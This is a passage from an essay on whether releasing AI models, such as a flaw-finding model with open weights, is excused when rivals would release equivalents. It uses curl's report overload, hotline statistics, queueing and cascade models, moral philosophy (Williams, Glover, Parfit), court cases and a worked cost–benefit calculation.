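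These experiments show that the lie can work, but not that AI is the reason, because the researchers didn't vary how easily people could make fakes, and a simple denial did almost as well as a claim of misinformation. Politicians were also dismissing real evidence before convincing deepfakes were common. In 2017, for example, an American mayor called genuine recordings of his remarks "phony, engineered tapes". The video results are the most relevant to deepfakes and are mostly reassuring, but they predate today's video generators.

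A liar's dividend can matter a great deal in a fragile situation. Schiff and colleagues cite Gabon, where a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup. Trust in video also has a drawback, because someone who truthfully says that a video of them is fake may not be believed.

### How separate harms combine

Suppose an office can handle 1,000 cases a day and receives 900. Two companies then release AI tools, and misuse of each tool adds 90 cases a day. Either tool alone would bring the total to 990, which the office could handle. Together they raise the total by 20%, to 1,080, so the backlog grows by 80 cases a day, or 2,400 in a 30-day month. By then a new case waits 2.4 days. After a year at this rate, a new case would wait about 29 days.

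Each company can truthfully say that its tool alone would have caused no backlog. But adding up the two separate effects gives zero, even though the tools together cause a backlog. The first tool released uses up most of the office's spare capacity, and the second causes the whole backlog. A company that releases a tool because similar ones already exist may therefore do more harm than the company that went first. The people who wait longer may have no connection to either tool.

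Delays begin before the office reaches its limit, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one worker handles them one at a time, and the time each case takes also varies at random. If u is the share of the worker's capacity in use, the average number of cases waiting or in progress is

u / (1 − u).

This is 9 when u is 90% and 99 when u is 99%, so a 10% increase in cases makes the queue eleven times as long, even though the worker can still keep up on average.

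Recovery can be slow. If the office's workload falls back to 900 cases a day, it needs 24 days to clear one month's backlog. If exhausted staff leave and capacity falls to 850 cases a day, the backlog keeps growing even after the original cause has gone.

### The flood of reports at curl

The best-documented overload of 2026 was at curl, Daniel Stenberg's data-transfer program, which a small team maintains. Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles use it, and the project estimates perhaps thirty billion installations.

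From 2019 the curl project paid people who reported vulnerabilities. The programme uncovered 87 for a little over $100,000, but curl ended it on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg gave three reasons: a flood of worthless AI-written reports, a decline in the quality of other reports, and reporters who cared more about exaggerating flaws than helping to fix them. He suspected that the reward money was a large part of the problem. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%, so the team had to examine more than twenty reports for each vulnerability it found, up from fewer than seven.

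AI wasn't the only cause. HackerOne, the company whose website handled curl's reports, found no meaningful increase at comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, even though people who reported flaws to those projects could use the same AI models. Curl had tried milder remedies first. LWN, a technology news site, reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day.

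The bad reports soon became rare, but the total kept rising. Curl briefly moved its reports to another website, then returned to HackerOne in March without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) stated that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have helped reduce the bad reports, but AI tools were also improving. In an informal poll, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

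Accurate reports can be harder to cope with than false ones, because maintainers feel obliged to fix the problems reported. In a series of posts including *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

The team then stopped accepting reports for the whole of July. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced the break and a two-week delay to the next release. No emergency arose, and the maintainers rested and caught up on neglected work, according to *What the bliss taught us* (2026). When the break ended, Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it, but he said he would be surprised if they had. The flood of reports to his other security teams, which had taken no break, had hardly slowed.

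The relief didn't last. On 26 October curl began handling all but the most serious flaws in public, so that more people could help. *curl on OSS-Scanner* acknowledges that attackers can now read about these flaws before users have the repaired version. The overload has thus had a systemic effect, making curl's users slightly less safe whether or not anyone ever exploits a particular flaw.

AI tools have also made curl safer, leading to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Few of Anthropic's 45 reports described vulnerabilities, but 41 identified real problems. Anthropic's scanner also led to a fix for one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which in rare circumstances could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer.

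The pressure also affected projects indirectly. HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that has paid more than $1.5 million in rewards since 2012, because AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties* explains that the volunteer project had no budget of its own and had to stop paying rewards. HackerOne had found no meaningful increase in reports to Node.js, so the project seems to have lost its rewards because of an increase that mostly affected other projects.

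### What the child-protection figures show

Hotlines that deal with child sexual abuse material are also likely to be overloaded. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) describes investigators as overwhelmed, but the most striking figures measure growth in one kind of material, not growth in workload.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs Britain's hotline for reporting child sexual abuse imagery. In the United States, companies and the public report to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The IWF's figures come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) and the IWF's own *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The American figures come from NCMEC.

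| What the hotline counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF: all confirmed reports | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |
| IWF: reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| IWF: realistic AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| IWF: AI videos alone | 13 | 3,440 | 265 times as many |
| NCMEC: reports linked to generative AI | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22 times as many |
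| NCMEC: the same, leaving out Amazon's in 2025 | 67,000 | About 400,000 | 6 times as many |

AI videos multiplied, but realistic AI material appeared in only about one in 640 of the IWF's confirmed reports and accounted for about 1.5% of the increase in reports. If the counts use the same definitions, the number of AI still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, possibly because people were switching to videos.

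The American total is even easier to misread because Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, and NCMEC explains that these concerned possible abuse material in AI training data. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 was of AI-generated material, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Amazon had automatically scanned its training data and found known images of real victims. More than 7,000 of the reports that didn't come from Amazon involved users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material.

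Amazon's reports contained nothing that investigators could act on, yet they made up about 5% of the 21.3 million reports counted in NCMEC's *The work never stops*. A measure meant to protect children may therefore have added to the workload, though the figures don't measure how much staff time the reports took.

The number of reports can also understate the workload. A video may take longer to check than a picture, and an analyst may spend hours trying to identify a child who doesn't exist while a real child waits for help. These concerns are reasonable, but testing them would require data on staff time and delays.

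There is clearer evidence that reports from children themselves have increased recently. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

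### Shared weaknesses and cascades

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers on a given day. If the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance that ten or more hospitals fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the hospitals rely on the same program, so that they can only fail together, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail. Ambulances can take patients from one affected hospital to its neighbours, but not if the neighbours have lost their computers too.

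The same average number of failures can cause very different amounts of harm. Even without an attack, a faulty update can expose a weakness that many systems share. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

AI models can also become shared weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues warn that if a few models dominate, their subtle flaws will appear everywhere, and that nobody can predict such effects by testing a model on its own. For example, if software companies all use the same model to check their code, they may all miss the same flaw.

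Failures can also spread from one system to another, in what engineers call a cascade. If each failure causes m further failures on average, and m is less than 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m).

The total is two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. If m reaches 1, the formula gives no limit, and the cascade may continue until there are no systems left to disrupt. A change that makes systems more dependent on one another can therefore do more harm than several extra attacks. Goemans and colleagues give the example of AI agents in financial markets, where each agent's reaction could set off others. Their example is a prediction about wide use of AI agents, whereas the strain on curl has already happened.

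### Structural risk and the EU's "systemic risk"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They recommend also taking a structural perspective, which means asking how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects the technology.

One of their examples is a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Less pressure to hide the car's weaknesses would have helped, as might better software.

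The structural perspective undermines the sixth premise, but it also gives supporters of release a reply. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. A developer could accept that and argue that its own restraint would achieve little. But if the danger lies in the situation, the developer still has a reason to support shared rules, inspections or extra capacity for overloaded institutions.

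The phrase "systemic risk" causes confusion here because it has different meanings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it for threats that emerge from complex systems without anyone intending them. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act uses it for risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the models.

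Under the EU definition, a terrorist's use of an advanced model to make a virus could be a systemic risk, although the resulting deaths would be first-order effects. The flood of reports at curl might not qualify, because people produced them with many different tools rather than a single advanced model. So a developer could carefully assess its model for the EU's systemic risks and still overlook the overload of institutions.

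### Adaptation and false alarms

Estimates of indirect harm can easily be too high, because institutions adapt. The imaginary office could hire staff, reject weak cases sooner or use AI to sort them. Curl ended its rewards, took a month off and opened its work to outsiders. Some of these changes had drawbacks, but the project is still repairing flaws, and the worthless reports that led it to end the rewards have almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg repeated a suggestion that discoveries of flaws might level off within a few years, as they did with an earlier method of automatic testing.

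Attacks can also prompt improvements that would otherwise have waited. If a hospital keeps better backups because of a theft, it may suffer less from the next attack or from a fire, and the calculation should include that benefit. One repair to curl can eventually protect billions of devices, so the total benefit of defensive use may also exceed what a count of the attacks it stopped would show.

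Forecasts of indirect harm have a mixed record. The disruption that many people feared AI fakes would cause in the 2024 elections largely didn't happen. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Both findings count against predictions of a flood of persuasive fakes. But they cover only published AI content, so they can't rule out that fakes deterred some people from running, or that they created a "liar's dividend" by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake.

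The warnings themselves may do harm. If Chesney and Citron are right, teaching people that any video could be fake makes it easier for a guilty politician to deny a real one. Exaggerated warnings can also lead people to spend too much on defence or withdraw from public life unnecessarily. Correcting a particular claim may be safer. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim removed the small gain in support the claim had produced.

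## Is "someone else would have done it" an excuse?

Suppose a developer could show that releasing the flaw-finding model would leave the world no worse off, because a rival was about to release one just like it. According to the seventh premise of the no-difference argument, the developer would do no wrong by releasing it. That premise is a claim about what people owe one another, so measurement can't settle it. Philosophers have argued about the excuse for decades, and courts have ruled on versions of it.

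The best-known example comes from *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

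A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm results overall, would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer, let alone the obvious one. George would be making the weapons himself, and Williams complained that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

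### How far the excuse would stretch

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, had more sympathy with the utilitarian answer. In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003), he observed that the excuse would also cover a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since somebody else would always take the job. Few people would accept it from them. Yet Glover thought the excuse was very hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences.

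Glover wasn't satisfied with the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how we describe "that". It would be terrible if every chemist worked on weapons. But George would be taking a weapons job that an equally able chemist would otherwise take, and if everyone in exactly that position did the same, the result would be no worse. We could ignore what other people will do, but then following the test can lead to disaster, such as when a country disarms alone among armed enemies.

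Glover put more weight on side effects. George might find more useful research to do elsewhere, while the rival probably wouldn't look for any. Refusing on principle could make weapons work a little less respectable among George's colleagues and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he could without being sacked, he would have to deceive his employer every day, and that habit might spread to the rest of his life.

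Williams doubted that effects like these would change the utilitarian's answer, because few people would hear of George's decision and most of those who did would already have made up their minds about such work. This is a fair point about George but a poor one about a leading AI company, whose rivals, customers and regulators notice what it releases. Some rivals may then feel freer to do the same. Glover called a self-reinforcing change like this a spiral. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell.

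Side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover accepted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. He also criticised people who would refuse whatever the consequences. He named this policy after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover argued that other people may suffer when someone refuses in order to avoid doing wrong themselves. We can admire George's horror of weapons and still think it led him to the wrong decision.

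### Harm that people do together

A different reply is that we should judge George's act, or a company's, together with what others do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if only one of them had fired. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither of them would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

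Without a limit, the set would include innocent people. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here is X and Y.

Two companies that publish equally dangerous models are in much the same position as X and Y, so neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The same is true of a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are already weak.

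George's case is harder, because his rival never does any of the research. The same goes for a company that releases a model first because it expects others to release theirs. If the others do release theirs, they and the company together make the capability available, and Parfit's principle applies to all of them. If the others would never have released anything, the company alone made it available. The excuse works only if the others would have released their models but don't because the company already has. A company can hardly ever know that this will happen.

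Parfit also considered harms too small for anyone to notice. In one example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit thought each torturer acts just as wrongly as if he had inflicted all of a single victim's pain himself.

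Glover made the same point by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would miss the bean that any one bandit took, but together the bandits leave every villager hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

### A small chance of a large harm

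We may not need to appeal to groups at all if each act has some chance of making a difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Twenty-four out of 25 purchases have no effect on the farm, but the 25th prompts an order for another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken. In general, if one act in every n triggers a harm of size B, the expected harm of each act is

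(1/n) × B,

which equals the average harm per act. On this view, it is no excuse that a particular act probably changed nothing.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the chance is often far smaller than 1/n. Suppose Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more the next month if he sold more than 18,000, but a customer who knows his record can be almost certain that sales won't come near that number. The expected effect of buying one shirt is therefore close to zero rather than one extra shirt. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that shops throw away or sell for dog food.

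An example based on the flood of reports at curl can be used to compare the two views. Suppose a team of volunteers can handle 1,000 reports a month. If they receive any more, they miss a serious flaw that costs users £1 million. Somebody is about to send a worthless report. It will cause the harm only if other people send exactly 1,000 reports that month, so the expected harm depends on how likely that is. In the last two rows of the table, the number of reports from other people follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50.

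| Reports from other people | Chance that one more causes the harm | Expected harm of one more |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any number from 501 to 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 |
| Average of 700 | About 1 in 8 billion | About a hundredth of a penny |
| Average of 950 | About 1 in 200 | About £4,800 |

In the first row, Kagan's case, the expected harm of one more report is about the same as the average harm of 1,001 reports that together cost £1 million. In the second row, Budolfson's case, spare capacity makes one more report almost harmless. In the third row, the team is already close to its limit, so one more report does more expected harm than the average.

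The second figure also holds only if the sender is sure about the spare capacity. If there is a 1% chance that the sender is wrong and is actually in the first row, the expected harm is about £10, roughly 80,000 times the second figure. Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest where people have a long and steady record to rely on, as Richard's customers do. Nobody has such a record for new AI capabilities. There are also only a few leading developers, and each release may reach millions of people, so a release is much more like ordering several thousand T-shirts than buying one.

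### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, agrees that the chance of making a difference can be too small to matter, but argues that an act can still help (Nefsky 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*). For example, many people who vote in a large election feel that they are helping their candidate win, even though they don't expect one vote to decide the result, and Nefsky thinks this feeling is correct.

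In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) sets out the conditions for this kind of help, using the example of passengers bailing water out of a sinking ship with buckets. One more bucketful can help if the ship might sink partly because too few people bail, and might stay afloat partly because enough do, even if it isn't the bucketful that saves the ship. But if the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, bailing is useless because the passengers are safe whatever they do.

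Asker objects that this account fails by the standards Nefsky applies to other theories. One of those standards is that a moral reason should be strong enough to outweigh a little pleasure or convenience. Knowing that a bucketful could help doesn't tell us how much trouble a passenger should go to.

Nefsky's own view is that the duty is "imperfect", meaning that people must do their part often enough, but not on every occasion. Someone worried about the climate should avoid flying much of the time, but no particular flight need be wrong. This view suits choices that people make repeatedly, but it fits open weights badly because a developer may face only a few decisions about whether to release them and can't reverse a release.

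Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also separates "open" cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, from "closed" ones, where it is already settled. George's case is closed, because Williams stipulates that the research will go ahead without him. Any reason George has to refuse must therefore be a reason not to take part in a harm he can't prevent. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem, and adds that there would be no puzzle about why George should refuse if the harm were not inevitable.

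Developers deciding whether to release a new capability can usually still affect when it spreads. They have little influence over that once anyone can download an equivalent model.

### How courts treat duplicate causes

Courts faced the problem of the two shooters long before Parfit wrote about it. They normally decide whether a defendant caused a loss by asking whether it would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test fails when two causes coincide and each was sufficient, because the loss would still have happened if one of them had been absent.

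In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire destroyed the plaintiff's timber. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss. It reasoned that otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape by blaming the other, and the victim would get nothing. The court was willing to excuse a defendant whose fire merged with one that lightning started. Many American courts now ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

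Asbestos raises a related problem. Suppose a man breathes in asbestos dust while working for one firm and then for another, and decades later develops mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors can't tell which firm's dust was responsible. If he breathed in the same amount at both, he can show only a 50% chance for each firm that it caused the disease, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. He would lose against both firms, even if both had been careless.

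In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this result and allowed such workers to claim from any employer that had carelessly and materially increased their risk of the disease. Parliament later made each of these employers liable for the full compensation, with a right to recover a share from the others. Unlike in the merged fires, only one firm's dust may have done the damage in the asbestos cases. But in both, judges changed the ordinary test rather than let every careless party escape liability.

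These rulings cover people who actually contributed to a harm or a risk. Pointing to someone who would have contributed but didn't is an even weaker defence. For example, a murderer can't escape conviction by proving that a second assassin was waiting to kill the victim.

The comparison is limited because the railway and the employers were already at fault for carelessness, and the courts were deciding who should pay. The rulings therefore don't establish that releasing a particular model is careless, but they do undermine the idea that careless conduct becomes innocent because somebody else's was just as harmful.

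### Coal that other mines would supply

Two disputes about coal are closer to the developer's excuse, because they concerned permission for something that hadn't happened yet. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), environmental groups challenged four leases that would extend two Wyoming mines, which produced about a fifth of America's coal. The bureau had concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to the country's carbon emissions, because other mines would supply just as much coal.

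A federal appeals court rejected this conclusion because the bureau had no evidence for it and it conflicted with basic economics. If the mines produced less, coal would become more expensive and power companies would burn somewhat less of it, as in the earlier calculation with elasticities. The court required the bureau to redo its analysis but didn't cancel the leases. It objected to the claim that substitution would be complete, and did not decide whether mining the coal was wrong.

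An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). A company wanted to open a coal mine near Gloucester, New South Wales, and argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy their coal elsewhere. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no evidence that other mines would inevitably fill the gap. He also held that if a mine would certainly do unacceptable harm, the possibility of another mine doing the same harm is no reason to approve it. He refused permission, though partly because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community.

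Other courts have accepted the argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal left in place a lower court's finding that the proposed Alpha mine would not increase global emissions, because power stations would burn other coal if the mine were not built. So the result can depend on the evidence before the court.

The economic reasoning in the American case applies only partly to AI, because opening a new coal mine is expensive while copying a published model costs almost nothing. It applies much better before anyone has published an equivalent model, when the claim that rivals will supply one anyway is a forecast that needs evidence.

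### The unilateralist's curse

A prediction that someone else would have done it can come true because one person misjudges the danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will be badly mistaken, even if everyone means well.

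Suppose several developers each have an equivalent model, and that its release would do £10 million more harm than good. None of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate, with an error that follows a bell curve, averages zero and has a standard deviation of £10 million. A developer releases the model if it estimates that the benefits are greater than the harms. Each developer has about a 16% chance of making that mistake, so with N developers the chance that at least one releases the model is

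1 − 0.84^N.

| Developers | Chance that at least one releases the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If the five developers averaged their estimates and released the model only when the average was positive, the chance of release would be about 1%. If they took a majority vote, it would be about 3%.

Suppose one of the twenty developers wants to release the model and asks whether somebody else would do it anyway. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the other nineteen would. The excuse is nearly true, but only because so many developers are free to act on their own mistakes. With five developers, the chance that at least one of the other four would release the model is only about 50%, so holding back would still prevent an expected loss of £5 million.

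Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share what they know, defer to the group's judgement, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In the example, if each of the five developers released the model only when it estimated a net benefit of at least £8.2 million, the chance of a release would fall from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single developer. Even with this threshold, if a release would actually do £10 million more good than harm, the chance that at least one developer would go ahead would still be more than 98%.

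Other developers' restraint is also evidence that a model is dangerous. If four of them have assessed an equivalent model and judged it too dangerous to release, the fifth should suspect that its own estimate is too favourable. The evidence is weaker if they all relied on the same faulty test or held back for commercial reasons. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the problem is reversed when any one member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group may pass up something good.

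### When being replaceable matters

Sometimes it matters that somebody else will do the job. In another of Parfit's examples, floodwater is rising around a hundred miners, and four people can save them all by standing on a platform that works a lift. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and only I can save ten other people elsewhere. I should go and save the ten. If I stayed to share the credit for saving the miners, the ten would die and no more miners would be saved.

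The same reasoning can justify taking a harmful job to make it less harmful. If George's rival would finish a new weapon in four years and George could stretch the work to six, he would delay the weapon by two years. But he would achieve nothing if he worked as fast as the rival, or if his employer noticed he was stalling and replaced him after a month. He would also have to hide his motives. *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) treats the case as a dilemma about sabotage and whether such deception can be justified.

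A careful AI developer that enters a race to make it safer can be more open about its aims than George could. But, as in the earlier example of three developers, it must be careful enough to lower the overall risk and must not make the others hurry, and it hasn't replaced anybody if it only adds one more competitor.

The people who judge whether these conditions hold usually have something to gain. George needs the salary, and a developer wants customers. Glover knew that his view was open to abuse, because if everyone felt free to break ordinary rules after a subtle calculation of the consequences, many people would miscalculate in their own favour. He considered whether such a morality should be practised in secret, but thought few cases would justify secrecy. A company that releases a model to the public has to explain why, so secrecy would not solve the problem there.

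Self-interest also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose the prospect of profit leads each of the five developers in the example to overestimate the benefits of release by £5 million. Each then has a 31% chance of wrongly releasing the model, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 58% to 84%. Averaging their estimates would protect them less, because the estimates are all biased in the same direction. They would need a judgement from someone who doesn't profit from the release.

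## Counting indirect effects in a release decision

Even an assessor with no stake in a release has to weigh the break-ins it would enable against the repairs, and the benefit of a few months' delay against the needs of honest users. The assessor can combine these in one calculation. Some inputs will be measurements and others little better than guesses, so it helps to check how much the result changes when the guesses change.

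### Preventing misuse without preventing use

The "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" of Anderljung and Hazell is a simple place to start. They judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the harm from misuse with the benefit from legitimate use:

(number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use).

The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each:

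(share of misuses caught / share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse / effect on a caught use).

If the product is greater than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

Suppose one use of the flaw-finding model in 10,000 is a misuse. The average misuse does £500,000 of damage and the average legitimate use is worth £40, so the value ratio is 1.25. A filter blocks 80% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses. Half the harm from the blocked misuses still occurs through other tools, while blocked legitimate users lose 80% of the value. The targetedness ratio is (80/5) × (50/80), or 10. Multiplying the two ratios gives 12.5, so the filter is clearly worthwhile.

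Withdrawing the model would block all misuse and all legitimate use of it. The targetedness ratio would fall to 50/80, or 0.625, and the product to 0.78. So filtering the model can be justified even when withdrawing it is not, although misuse does more harm in total than legitimate use does good.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability are most likely to be justified under three conditions:

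- Measures that limit the damage or punish the offender afterwards are not enough.
- The harm from misuse is large.
- The restriction can target misuse without affecting much legitimate use.

One of their examples is a program for discovering drugs. In 2021 two researchers changed it to favor toxic molecules instead of safe ones. Within hours, running on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including some it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Chemical attacks are hard to defend against, and a hosted version could show very toxic results only to approved researchers. Fraudulent emails meet the third condition less well, because they are hard for a model to distinguish from marketing.

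The ratios can include indirect effects. Anderljung and Hazell mention that restricting academics' access could reduce scrutiny of AI, and that email would be much less useful without spam filters. But the ratios don't show when each effect occurs or whether anyone can reverse it, and an assessor needs to know both.

### The net value of a release

An assessor can write the net value of a release, V, as

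V = B − M − I − W.

Each term is a difference between releasing the model and a stated alternative, such as keeping it on the company's own servers.

| Term | What it covers | What an assessor can measure |
|---|---|---|
| B | Added benefits to users and defenders | Surveys, sales and counts of repaired flaws give a rough figure |
| M | Added damage from direct misuse, after substitution | Trials can measure uplift, but nobody can observe displacement before the release |
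| I | Indirect harm, such as overloaded institutions and rivals' responses | Queues and defensive spending are measurable afterwards, but rivals' responses require a forecast |
| W | The cost of losing the option to withdraw the model | Mostly a judgement, because it depends on dangers that tests have missed |

I is negative if the indirect benefits exceed the indirect harms. W can be smaller than it first appears, because hosting also has irreversible risks. Commey, whose model of release policies has a similar structure, gives the examples of a security breach at the provider and political capture of the system.

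Much of B and M also rests on guesswork. Some inputs are unmeasured, as already mentioned, and Commey points out that nobody knows how often a host's safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

### A worked case

In an invented case, a company hosts the flaw-finding model with safeguards and is deciding whether to publish the weights today. A rival will publish an equally good open-weight model in six months, whatever the company does. After that anyone can use the rival's model, so the direct effects of publishing last only six months. The company is considering effects over the next two years.

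In those six months, open weights would be worth £45 million more than the hosted service to ordinary users, such as firms that can't send their code to anyone else. Defenders whom the safeguards block would use the weights to prevent £30 million of damage. Criminals would do £100 million of damage with the weights, but they would have done £40 million of it anyway with other tools. The displacement rate is therefore 40%, and publishing would add £60 million of damage. Counting only direct effects, publishing would produce a net gain of £15 million (£45 million + £30 million − £60 million).

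The delay changes this result. If the company keeps hosting the model, defenders will use the six months to make repairs they would otherwise never make. These repairs would lower the damage by £10 million a year for the remaining 18 months, so publishing now gives up a £15 million reduction in damage.

The rival also responds by publishing a more powerful model in nine months instead of a year, to win back attention. That model does £40 million more harm than good each year, so releasing it three months early adds £10 million of net harm.

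Meanwhile, thousands of new users send reports to the volunteers who maintain free software. The volunteers then take longer to fix serious flaws, and attackers use those flaws to do another £9 million of damage.

Finally, there is a 6% chance that, a month after publication, somebody discovers a dangerous use that the company's tests missed, which would cause £240 million of damage a year. A company hosting the model could block that use, but one that had published the weights could do nothing during the five months before the rival's model arrived. The damage over those months would be £100 million, so the expected damage is 6% of that, or £6 million.

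| Effect of publishing instead of hosting | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to ordinary users | +£45 million | +£45 million |
| Benefit to defenders | +£30 million | +£75 million |
| Added direct misuse | −£60 million | +£15 million |
| Lost repairs | −£15 million | £0 |
| Rival's earlier release | −£10 million | −£10 million |
| Overloaded volunteers | −£9 million | −£19 million |
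| Lost option to withdraw | −£6 million | −£25 million |

The company should therefore keep hosting the model, although the direct effects alone favoured publishing it. But this conclusion is fragile. The next table varies the displacement rate and the indirect harm (£34 million in the original case) and nothing else.

| Displacement rate | No indirect harm | Indirect harm of £17 million | Indirect harm of £34 million |
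|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +£9 million | −£8 million | −£25 million |
| 60% | +£29 million | +£12 million | −£5 million |
| 80% | +£49 million | +£32 million | +£15 million |

If the indirect harm is counted in full, publishing is better once displacement passes 65%. At 40% displacement, publishing is better only if the indirect harm is below £9 million. In practice, higher displacement would probably reduce the indirect harm. If most attackers already have another source, six months of hosting gives defenders less of a head start, so the lost repairs matter less. High displacement is then an even stronger reason to publish than the table shows.

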